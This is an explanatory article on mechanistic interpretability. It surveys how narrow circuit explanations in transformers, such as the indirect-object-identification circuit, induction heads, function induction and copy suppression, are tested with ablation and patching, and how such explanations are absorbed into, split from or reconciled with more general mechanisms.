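# How Narrow Circuit Explanations Are Absorbed into More General Mechanisms

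## What is a circuit explanation, and when does one absorb another?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. The people who train a network don't choose what it learns, and the finished network is a very large collection of numbers with no description of how it works. Researchers usually study one behaviour at a time. They look for the parts of the network that produce the behaviour, then try to say what each part does. These parts and the connections between them make up a *circuit*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit more formally as a subgraph of the network's computational graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges.

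A circuit explanation lists the components that matter for a behaviour and assigns each of them a role. Two teams can agree on the list and still disagree about the roles. Both the list and the roles are causal claims. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the word "mechanistic", and the narrow technical one covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms between a network's input and its output. Finding that a component is active whenever a name appears would not qualify, because researchers have to change the component and show that the behaviour changes with it.

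Most circuit explanations start from a narrow task because narrow tasks are tractable. Some of these explanations later turned out to be special cases of more general mechanisms, and some broad explanations had to be narrowed.

### How a transformer predicts a word

The language models discussed here are *transformers*. Suppose one of them has to continue the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes the token and its place in the sentence. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them, so the vector at any position is a running sum of what earlier layers have added there. This sum is called the *residual stream*.

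Each layer contains two kinds of component. *Attention heads* carry information from one position to another. Feed-forward blocks, or MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), transform the vector at each position without reference to the others. If h₀ is the initial encoding, the vector after L layers is

h_L = h₀ + Σ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ), with k running from 1 to L,

leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

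After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score, called its *logit*, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and a token whose logit is d higher than another's is e^d times as probable. Because the final vector is a sum that includes each head's output, a researcher can isolate a single head's contribution and estimate how much it raises or lowers the logit for "Mary".

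Heads themselves divide into two halves. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that where a head takes its information from is separable from what it reads there and writes at its destination. With xᵢ for the vector at the current position and xⱼ for the vector at an earlier one, the two halves are

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

output(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

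The *QK circuit* compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to one. A head "attends to" Mary when the weight on Mary's position is large. The *OV circuit* (output and value) determines what the head adds to the running sum when it attends to a position. Two heads can therefore attend to the same word and add opposite contributions to the sum.

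### The circuit for indirect object identification

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes the sentence about the store. The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. They called the task *indirect object identification*, or IOI, and generated prompts for it by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the *logit difference*, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit on 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

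The task is still a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies it again in GPT-2 Small, and *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studies it in larger models, including LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model follows a rule simple enough for a person to apply: collect the names (John, Mary, John), discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

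The process starts at the second "John". *Duplicate-token heads* attend from there to the first "John" and add a record of its position to the running sum. *Induction heads* add the same record with the help of *previous-token heads*, which copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "and". Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it, so here they attend from the second "John" to that "and". They are better known for raising the logit of the token they attend to, but in this circuit their output indicates where the first "John" is.

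*S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) act at the last word, "to", where the model makes its prediction. They attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and move the record stored there to the last word. The record enters the queries of the next group of heads and reduces their attention to "John". Wang and colleagues separated two signals in the record, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself, by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from prompts in which they had altered one or both. The position signal had more than twice the effect of the name signal. The logit difference was about 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each variable is +1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and the name variable is 0 for an unrelated name.

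*Name mover heads* also act at "to". With "John" suppressed, they attend mainly to "Mary" (0.59 on average). Their OV circuits copy whatever name they attend to, which raises the logit of "Mary", and the model answers "Mary". Wang and colleagues tested the copying separately by simulating perfect attention to a name and reading off the logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

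The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The label 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy "John" onto the following word |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Point from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Supply the same pointer by way of the word after "John" |
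| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute mainly when the name movers are missing |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |

### How the researchers tested it

The crudest intervention is *ablation*, which replaces a component's output with something uninformative to see what the model loses. Wang and colleagues found that replacing outputs with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the average value of an output as a constant. They instead used *mean ablation*, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference prompts. For these prompts they used sentences with three different names, because averaging over the IOI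 prompts would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice, which the circuit relies on.

*Activation patching* is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an internal state, and inserts it into a run on a different prompt. If the prompts differ only in which name is repeated, any change in the answer comes from that difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of the swap matters. Inserting a state from the intact prompt into a run on the corrupted prompt tests whether that state is enough to restore the behaviour. Inserting a corrupted state into an intact run tests whether the behaviour needs the original state. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one changes nothing, while restoring one fully restores the behaviour. If the job takes both heads, corrupting one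 breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one does not repair it.

Wang and colleagues introduced a finer version, *path patching*, which changes a head's output only along its connections to chosen later components. Working backwards, they found the name movers by patching paths to the logits, then the S-inhibition heads by patching paths to the name movers' queries, and then the heads that detect the repetition by patching paths to the S-inhibition heads.

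They then measured how much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for on its own, a property called *faithfulness*. When they mean-ablated all attention outside the circuit, the model retained 87% of its original logit difference. This is a good score compared with the 60–80% of variation in behaviour that Barez and colleagues give as typical for circuits, though the two measures are not the same. The feed-forward blocks kept running during this test. Ablating all of them except the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the behaviour depends on parts of the model that the explanation does not describe.

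Faithfulness is also easier to achieve than it sounds. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. But a circuit can match the model in normal operation while omitting components that the model can fall back on. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads made up for the loss, an effect called *self-repair*. They therefore added a test of *completeness*, which checks whether the circuit and the model still agree when the same heads are removed from both. Removing random heads or whole classes of heads produced no large disagreement. A search for the worst case, however, found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The researchers found no interpretable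 pattern in those heads.

The proposed rule, "discard the repeated name and output the other", does not explain why two heads favour the wrong name over the right one. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 *increased* the logit difference, so these heads normally reduce it. They attend to the names much as name movers do, but their OV circuits write in the opposite direction. On the copying test with the sign reversed, they scored 98%, against 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues named them *negative name mover heads* and speculated that they help the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily. They also found that ablating the name movers made both heads' contributions less negative, and that 10.7's turned positive. On repeated sequences of random tokens, where there are no names to move, both heads lowered the logit of the correct next token. Wang and colleagues did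 not propose a mechanism for either observation.

### Absorbing, reconciling, splitting, refuting

Two explanations are *rivals* when they address the same behaviour and cannot both be complete as stated. Explanations that name different heads are not necessarily rivals. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) found training runs of one language model that perform a task about equally well with one, two or at least three heads, so explanations of different runs can name different heads and both be true.

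An explanation *absorbs* a narrower one when it predicts the narrower one's observations as special cases and also holds outside that setting. The narrower explanation is still true, but it is no longer a separate fact. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) absorbed the narrower account of the negative name movers by explaining them as heads that lower the logit of any token that appears earlier in the text and that earlier layers predict.

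To *reconcile* two rival explanations is to show that they describe different parts or realisations of one mechanism. Suppose one team had traced only the duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 Small and another only the induction heads. Their accounts of how the model registers the second "John" would conflict, even though both sets of heads send the same pointer to the same later heads. Researchers had a real dispute of this kind about small networks trained to multiply permutations.

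A general explanation is *split* when the cases it grouped together turn out to need different explanations. The backup name movers are a partial example. Wang and colleagues found that four of the eight heads with that label behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to "John".

An explanation is *refuted* when an observation contradicts it and every narrower version of it. Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Equivalent self-repair in a model trained without dropout would refute this guess. McDougall and colleagues gave evidence that copy suppression, which accounts for some of the self-repair on this task, also occurs in models trained without dropout. This doesn't fully refute the guess, because dropout could still contribute to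 the rest of the self-repair.

Of these relations, absorption is the easiest to claim too early. Three things have to hold before the claim is worth much.

The broader explanation has to predict the old observations, including their direction and exceptions. For heads 10.7 and 11.10, it must explain why they attend to "Mary", why they lower her logit, and why the effect shrinks when the name movers are gone. The copy-suppression account predicts the shrinkage because, without the name movers, earlier layers predict "Mary" less strongly, leaving less to suppress. The hedging hypothesis was compatible with the shrinkage but gave no reason to expect it.

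The more general explanation also has to hold on new inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a patching result applies only to the distribution of prompts it was measured on, and for IOI that distribution is 15 templates. An explanation fitted to two narrow tasks may just be two separate explanations listed together. McDougall and colleagues therefore ran their main tests on ordinary web text, where most passages have nothing to do with indirect objects.

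Finally, it should add a prediction that could fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a similar standard for any single circuit: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, the effect should carry over to held-out examples, and the circuit should let researchers predict what editing a given component will do. Wang and colleagues tested such a prediction on their own circuit. If GPT-2 Small finds the answer by discarding repeated names, a second mention of Mary should push it towards the wrong answer, "John". They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model then preferred "John" 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. The prediction could have failed, although they conceded that someone who had never seen the circuit might have thought of the same test.

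Giving two things one name meets none of these requirements. One could call the name movers and the negative name movers "name heads", which would be accurate because all five attend to names and act on the logits of names. But nobody could use that description to predict whether ablating a given head makes "Mary" more or less likely.

A head's label can also be broader than the evidence supports. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, that earlier work on the IOI task had labelled a previous-token head. Across 150 examples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. A general theory of previous-token heads that included this one because of its label would be wrong more often than not about where it attends most.

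## How much does the induction head explain beyond repeated text?

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models without MLPs a year before Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit. In those models, the heads simply continue repeated text. This behaviour became the basis of a much broader claim, that induction heads carry out most *in-context learning*, which means performing a task from examples or patterns in the prompt without changing the weights.

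### The two-head circuit

Suppose a novel mentions "Mrs Dursley" and a page later the text reaches "Mrs" again. Call "Mrs" A and "Dursley" B, and treat each as one token, so that the text runs A B … A. The model predicts B in three steps:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from B to the token before it and adds a record to B's vector that amounts to "preceded by A".
2. At the second A, the induction head's QK circuit compares the current token with these records. The record at B matches, so the head attends to B.
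3. The induction head's OV circuit copies B to the current position, which raises the logit of B.

If tᵢ is the vector for the token at position i, and the previous-token head works perfectly, the induction head's attention score is

score(i, j) ≈ tᵢᵀ W tⱼ₋₁

where W combines the weights of both heads and gives high scores to identical tokens. The score depends on the token *before* position j. The token at j matters only once the head attends to it. A single head could not do this, because it computes its score from two positions alone, and B and the second A have nothing in common until an earlier head has stored A at B. One-layer models therefore don't form induction heads.

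In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a simplified two-layer transformer to look up the label of an item in a list of item–label pairs. They proved that training can move the weights along only 19 directions, whatever the size of the model, if the weights start at zero and the data have no preferred directions. Only three of the 19 grew large, and they correspond to the three steps above. When the researchers froze the other 16, the induction circuit still formed, slightly sooner.

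In a comment published with the paper that made the broad claim, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported replacing heads' attention patterns with idealised versions in a two-layer model trained on real text. Perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by ablating the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending only to exact A B … A matches and to the first token of the text recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. Even in this very small model, these rules leave about a quarter of what the induction head's attention contributes unexplained.

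### How to recognise an induction head

Reading the circuit from the weights is much harder in large models with MLPs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines induction heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens, where the model cannot rely on word pairs it learned in training. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to.

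The *prefix-matching score* measures the first condition. The researchers generate 25 random tokens, repeat them four times, and average the attention from each token to the tokens that came right after its earlier occurrences. A score of 1 would mean that all the attention goes to those tokens. A copying score, from −1 to 1, measures how much the head raises the logit of the attended token compared with others.

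Some heads attend to the right token but then lower its logit, so a high prefix-matching score is not enough to identify an induction head. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) set thresholds for both attending to the right token and raising its logit, and only seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used scores of this kind to find the training examples that promote induction, and a score that included the OV half worked better than one based on prefix matching alone.

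### From repeated text to most in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads also complete patterns by similarity. If A\* is followed by B\* and a similar token A appears later, the head would promote a token B that resembles B\*. They hypothesised that such heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

To measure in-context learning without choosing a task, they compared how well a model predicts late and early tokens. *Loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, measured in nats. Their *token-loss measure* is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. It is negative when the extra context helps, and its size is the amount of in-context learning.

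*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* tracked 34 models through training and measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, this difference jumped early on, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the correct token is about 1.5 times as probable, on a geometric average, at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same window. The models' predictions also changed in the way the induction head's rule implies, which is to predict whatever followed the current token earlier in the text, even where that rule gives the wrong answer. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing the name "Dursleys" after its earlier appearances, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs"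 had come before "Dursley".

Two things that appear together may share a cause, so the researchers also intervened on the architecture. They let each head blend the key at a position with the key before it:

kⱼ ← σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. The blend replaces the previous-token head, so one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change showed the jump that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models showed it earlier. This is good evidence that induction is the minimal mechanism that produces the jump, but it doesn't show that large models rely on nothing else.

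The strongest evidence came from ablating heads one at a time in models of up to six layers. In the models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In the models with MLPs, ablating these heads still reduced in-context learning, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret, because an MLP may combine information from several heads or may malfunction when its usual input changes. For the larger models (13 million to 13 billion parameters), the researchers had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each and did no ablations. They graded their own evidence as follows.

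| Models | Induction heads do some in-context learning | Induction heads do most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLPs | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

To make the claim about large models plausible, the researchers presented three heads from the 13-billion-parameter model. All three passed the test on random tokens. One copied text literally. Another, on a sentence given in English, French and German, attended to the word in the earlier language whose meaning should come next. A third was tested on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. On similar problems, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of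 the correct type, compared with about 25% if its attention were spread evenly over the four types. The researchers said that they hand-picked these examples. The translation head had a copying score of only 0.20, against 0.89 for the literal copier, so much of its effect probably passes through later layers.

The measure is another weakness. After the jump, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model score about the same, because larger models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens and subtracting the loss at token 50 removes it. A prompt with half a dozen short examples can fit into those 50 tokens, so the measure can miss much of what people usually mean by learning from examples. The choice of measure also affects which heads appear most important. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), ablating induction heads did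 more damage to the token-loss measure, while ablating the heads that build function vectors (vectors that make a model perform a task when added to another prompt) did more damage to accuracy on tasks with a few examples.

Later ablations better support the claim that induction heads do some in-context learning than the claim that they do most of it. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated the top induction head in small open models and measured how well the models completed copied sequences. This clearly did more damage than ablating random heads in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. In Pythia-70M, for instance, the measure fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. Because of self-repair, ablating several heads together could still have a strong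 effect even where ablating one has a weak effect.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) tested more directly whether other in-context learning depends on copying, by masking selected positions in the training text to discourage copying. The resulting model's accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens was 66% below that of an ordinary model. It still acquired abstractive in-context learning, where the answer does not appear in the prompt, and did so without the usual sudden change in loss. Strong literal copying is therefore not a precondition for abstractive in-context learning. The result is less decisive against the similarity version of the hypothesis, because some copying remained and a head that matches by meaning might survive training that discourages verbatim repetition.

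### Matching by context

Part of the similarity version has support. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that the two-layer circuit can weight all earlier contexts by how much they overlap with the current one, even when the matching tokens are not adjacent. The weights grow exponentially with the overlap, and exact matching is the special case in which all attention goes to the best match. This generalises the rule without adding parts to the circuit, but the proof shows only that parameters with this behaviour exist, not that training finds them.

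*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) studied an unmodified model with 1,024 heads and identified the 40 whose attended stretch of text best predicted the next token. All 40 did so by copying the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token in that stretch. When there were several earlier occurrences, the heads correctly copied, in about a tenth of cases, from an occurrence other than the one that matching the preceding tokens would select. The occurrence they chose usually shared no preceding token with the current text, but such occurrences may simply be common, and the study did not measure how common. The heads seem to use the wider content of the passage in addition to the literal match, though they still copy only a single token.

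### Copying words and meanings

Single tokens are a poor unit for translation, because a word and its translation often split into different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

A model might split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers wrote a string of random tokens followed by the word, then repeated the string. In a corrupted version, they replaced everything before the repeat so there was nothing to copy. They then patched one head's output from the intact run into the corrupted run at the last position before the word was due to repeat. Next, they supplied "w" and measured how much the patch raised the probability of "ax". A head that copies one token at a time would raise only the probability of "w", so a head that raises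 the probability of "ax" probably carries the whole word. They averaged the increase over 1,024 names and phrases to get a concept-copying score, and used a similar test on the next random token to get a token-copying score.

The two scores picked out largely different heads. Across heads, they were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in the other three models. Token-level heads attended to the next token to copy, while *concept-level induction heads* attended to the last token of the next word, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word. Any single head had a tiny effect. Even the top concept-level head in Llama-2-7b, with roughly ten times the effect of the runner-up, raised the probability of the second piece by only 0.0011. The evidence for two routes therefore comes mainly from ablating many heads together.

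For that, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words followed by a parallel list to complete, with 1,024 prompts per task. In Llama-2-7b, the results separated clearly:

| Task | Without token-level heads | Without concept-level heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Largely unaffected | Drops |
| Copying English words | Largely unaffected | Largely unaffected |

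English copying still works after either ablation because either route can do it. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the effect of removing token-level heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, where token-level heads may be able to help with meaning.

With the top 32 token-level heads ablated, the models began to paraphrase, so something other than those heads must have conveyed the meaning. Asked to repeat a sentence that begins "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", Llama-2-7b produced "I have reread my comments on his lines" and reordered the rest. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line list comprehension.

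Patching suggests that the concept-level heads carry information that is independent of language. The researchers took the outputs of the top 80 such heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about the word "child" and inserted them into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt about a different word. The model answered with the Chinese word for "child". *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) found that concept-level heads also matter outside word lists. When a model has to retrieve the pronoun paired earlier with a person's occupation, ablating a small set of these heads causes large and consistent drops in accuracy.

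This result splits the group of heads that Olsson and colleagues described. They showed that some heads copy random tokens and also translate, but they chose their examples from heads that had passed the random-token test, so those examples could not include a concept-level head that fails it. Feucht and colleagues ranked every head on both kinds of copying and found only a few that do both.

### Carrying over an operation

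A prompt can also call for an answer that appears nowhere in it, in any form. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied *off-by-one addition*, where the correct way to continue "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=" is 7. All six models they tested picked up the pattern and improved with more examples. In these tests the correct answer was never among the example answers, so the models could not succeed by copying an earlier answer.

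They traced the behaviour in Gemma-2 9B by comparing prompts with ordinary sums and prompts with shifted ones. Path patching led to three groups of heads:

- Eight previous-token heads act at the answers in the examples and attend to the "=" before each. The model has already worked out 2 for "1+1=" and then meets a 3. On the researchers' reading, these heads record the discrepancy.
- Six *function induction heads* act at the final "=" and attend to the earlier answers. They pick up the record and write "+1" into the running sum.
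- Four "consolidation" heads in the last two layers appear to weigh the ordinary answer against the shifted one. Their exact role is unclear.

With 16 examples, the model scored 86% on off-by-one addition. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of the six function induction heads with the same heads' outputs from ordinary addition, the score fell to 0% and the model did ordinary addition perfectly. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference.

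To see what the heads write, the researchers added the heads' outputs to a prompt that doesn't involve addition, such as "2=2, 3=". Each head supplied part of the operation. For an input x, head 39.7 promoted x + 1, head 32.1 promoted all larger digits, and a weaker head, 24.9, suppressed x itself. Together, the outputs of nine heads (the six and three weaker ones) implemented "add one".

The same heads mattered when the task was to add two, to shift the letter of a multiple-choice answer, or to shift letters of the alphabet in a simple cipher. Ablating the six reduced accuracy to 12% on the shifted multiple-choice questions and 36% on the cipher, and ablating all nine reduced both to about zero. The model can pick up a shift from examples, but it mostly fails to pick up the condition for applying it. In base 8 addition, for example, the ordinary answer needs a correction only when the last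 digits add up to eight or more. In two sets of 100 problems that needed one, the model made the full correction 16 and 14 times.

Ye and colleagues also found the three groups in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, with some variation. In Gemma-2 9B, the circuit recovers 78.4% of the behaviour. Adding six more heads raises this to 89%, but two of them fit none of the three groups. Every operation they tested was some kind of shift, and they claim only to have found a case of function induction.

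### One mechanism or a shared form?

Everything above fits the description "match an earlier case and carry over what followed." Barez and colleagues describe larger models similarly, with a more complex mechanism but the same principle of retrieving tokens through repeated matches. The description could fit so many tasks because one mechanism is at work in all of them, or because several mechanisms share the same outline.

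| | What it matches | Where it attends | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level induction | The current token, against a record of what came before each earlier token | The token after the match | That token |
| Concept-level induction | Not traced | The end of the next word | The word's meaning |
| Function induction | Probably the "=" sign | Earlier answers | Part of an operation |

Function induction resembles the original induction circuit. At the final "=", a plain induction head would also attend to the earlier answers, because they follow the earlier "=" signs, and would then copy one of them, such as 5. If function induction heads match in the same way, they differ from plain induction heads in what they read at those positions and what their OV circuits do with it. Ablating the previous-token heads in Gemma-2 9B almost completely restored ordinary addition, so function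 induction also has the two-stage structure. But Ye and colleagues did not analyse the QK and OV circuits, and the match on "=" is an inference from where the heads attend. The outputs of the previous-token heads also promoted x − 1 as well as x + 1, which the hypothesis does not predict.

Concept-level induction is harder to fit into this explanation. The head attends to the end of a word, which may be several tokens after the context it has to match, so a record of the immediately preceding token would not be enough. Some other component has to bring the earlier context to the end of the word, and Feucht and colleagues did not trace it.

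In Llama-2-7b, which both teams studied, the function induction heads mostly differ from the concept-level heads. The six function induction heads are all in layers 29 to 31, whereas the concept-level heads concentrate in the early-middle layers, and the strongest is head 14.1. Token-level heads are more scattered and sometimes appear late, so these results don't rule out some overlap with the function induction heads.

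Even literal copying doesn't always use the same circuit. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second method in GPT-2, where an earlier head finds the first A and copies its *position* to the second A. The induction head then attends to the token after the first A. Masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks using the text on both sides, need information from both neighbours. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found that in small models of this kind, separate previous-token and next-token heads feed the induction heads.

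The general description therefore predicts roughly where a head will attend, but not what happens when researchers remove it. If one set of heads handled all these tasks, ablating the token-level heads would have ruined translation as well as nonsense copying. The context-weighted rule absorbs exact matching, at least in the two-layer circuit, because it yields exact matching as a special case. Nobody has yet shown an equivalent for meanings or operations. The missing experiment for concept-level heads is to patch paths into their keys, as Wang and colleagues did for the queries of the name movers, to find which earlier components determine what they match.

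## Why do some attention heads lower the score of the correct answer?

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 Small, the negative name mover heads, lower the logit of the correct answer, "Mary". Olsson and colleagues found similar heads that act on repeated text. After the second "Mrs", these heads attend to "Dursley", as an induction head would, but lower its logit. McDougall and colleagues call them *anti-induction heads*.

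Both names describe what a head does on one task, where it seems to hurt the model's performance. McDougall and colleagues explained both behaviors as *copy suppression*, which they studied most closely in head 10.7.

### Three steps

Take the text "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

1. Components in earlier layers predict "love", a token that is already in the text.
2. At "and", the copy-suppression head attends back to the earlier "love", because "love" is what the model currently predicts.
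3. The head's OV circuit writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

Without head 10.7, GPT-2 Small repeats "love". The head doesn't have to store the fact that the phrase ends in "war", since it only lowers the score of a repetition. Web text has many similar cases. In "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", the model tends to repeat "Adobe" where "passwords" should come.

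A copy-suppression head searches the text for the token that the model is about to output, whereas an induction head searches for the current token. In the name task, the name movers have already predicted "Mary" before head 10.7 runs, so the head finds "Mary" in the text and lowers its score, even though "Mary" is the correct answer.

To see how often the steps occur together, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions where head 10.7 had the greatest effect, which account for half of its total benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, a token from the text was among the model's ten strongest predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits it lowered most. The rate could differ in the rest of the text, where the head has less effect.

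### Reading the steps from the weights

For the third step, the researchers calculated what head 10.7 would do to every logit if it attended to a single token. They did this for the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens with the matrix

W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)

Here W_E holds the initial token vectors, MLP₀ is the first feed-forward block, and W_U converts a vector into logits. The matrix includes the first block because later components in GPT-2 Small use its output to identify tokens. Each column gives the effect of attending to one token, and the diagonal entry gives the effect on that token's own logit. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten lowest in its column. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "their".

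The pattern also held in running text. When the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time. The most suppressed token was often a variant of the attended one. For example, after "America's private prisons", the head attended to "prisons" and lowered the score of "prison". McDougall and colleagues therefore suggest that the head suppresses a small set of related words.

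For the second step, they set the query to the vector for a predicted token and calculated the head's attention score for every token that could appear earlier:

W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E)

For 95.72% of predicted tokens, the highest score went to the same token in the text. GPT-2 uses one matrix both to encode tokens and to score predictions, so the head might just match identical tokens, as duplicate-token heads do. To test this, the researchers built the query from the representation of a current token instead of a predicted one, and the match was much weaker.

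Both calculations use idealised inputs that contain only one token. Real queries and keys contain a lot more, so the weights alone can't show how much of the head's normal behaviour is copy suppression.

### How much of the head does copy suppression explain?

McDougall and colleagues answered this with an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. Of the output they kept, they preserved only the part that directly lowers the attended token's logit.

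They then compared the model's predictions with those of the unmodified model, using the *KL divergence*. If π(t) is the probability that the full model gives to token t, and ρ(t) is the probability after an ablation, then

D(π‖ρ) = Σ π(t) log(π(t) / ρ(t))

The divergence is zero if the two sets of predictions are identical. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

1 − (average D when only copy suppression remains) / (average D when the whole head is ablated)

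Suppose that only "war" and "love" can come next, with these invented probabilities:

| | "war" | "love" | Divergence from full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Only copy suppression remains | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.026 |
| Whole head ablated | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.193 |

On this text, copy suppression explains 1 − 0.026/0.193, or 87%, of the head's effect. On a second text with divergences of 0.040 and 0.050, it would explain only 20%. The divergences average 0.033 and 0.1215 over both texts, which gives 73%, while a simple average of the two percentages would be 53%. The first figure is higher because the measure gives more weight to texts where removing the head makes a large difference.

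On web text, the result for head 10.7 was 76.9%. Other choices of ablation and measure gave quite different figures:

| What remains of head 10.7 | Measure | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression only | Divergence | 76.9% |
| Copy suppression only, in the 1% of cases where the head matters most | Divergence | 88.1% |
| Attention to strongly predicted tokens, with any output | Divergence | 95.2% |
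| Any attention, with only the suppressing output | Divergence | 81.1% |
| Copy suppression only | Average change in loss | 82% |
| Copy suppression only | Average size of the change in loss | 45% |

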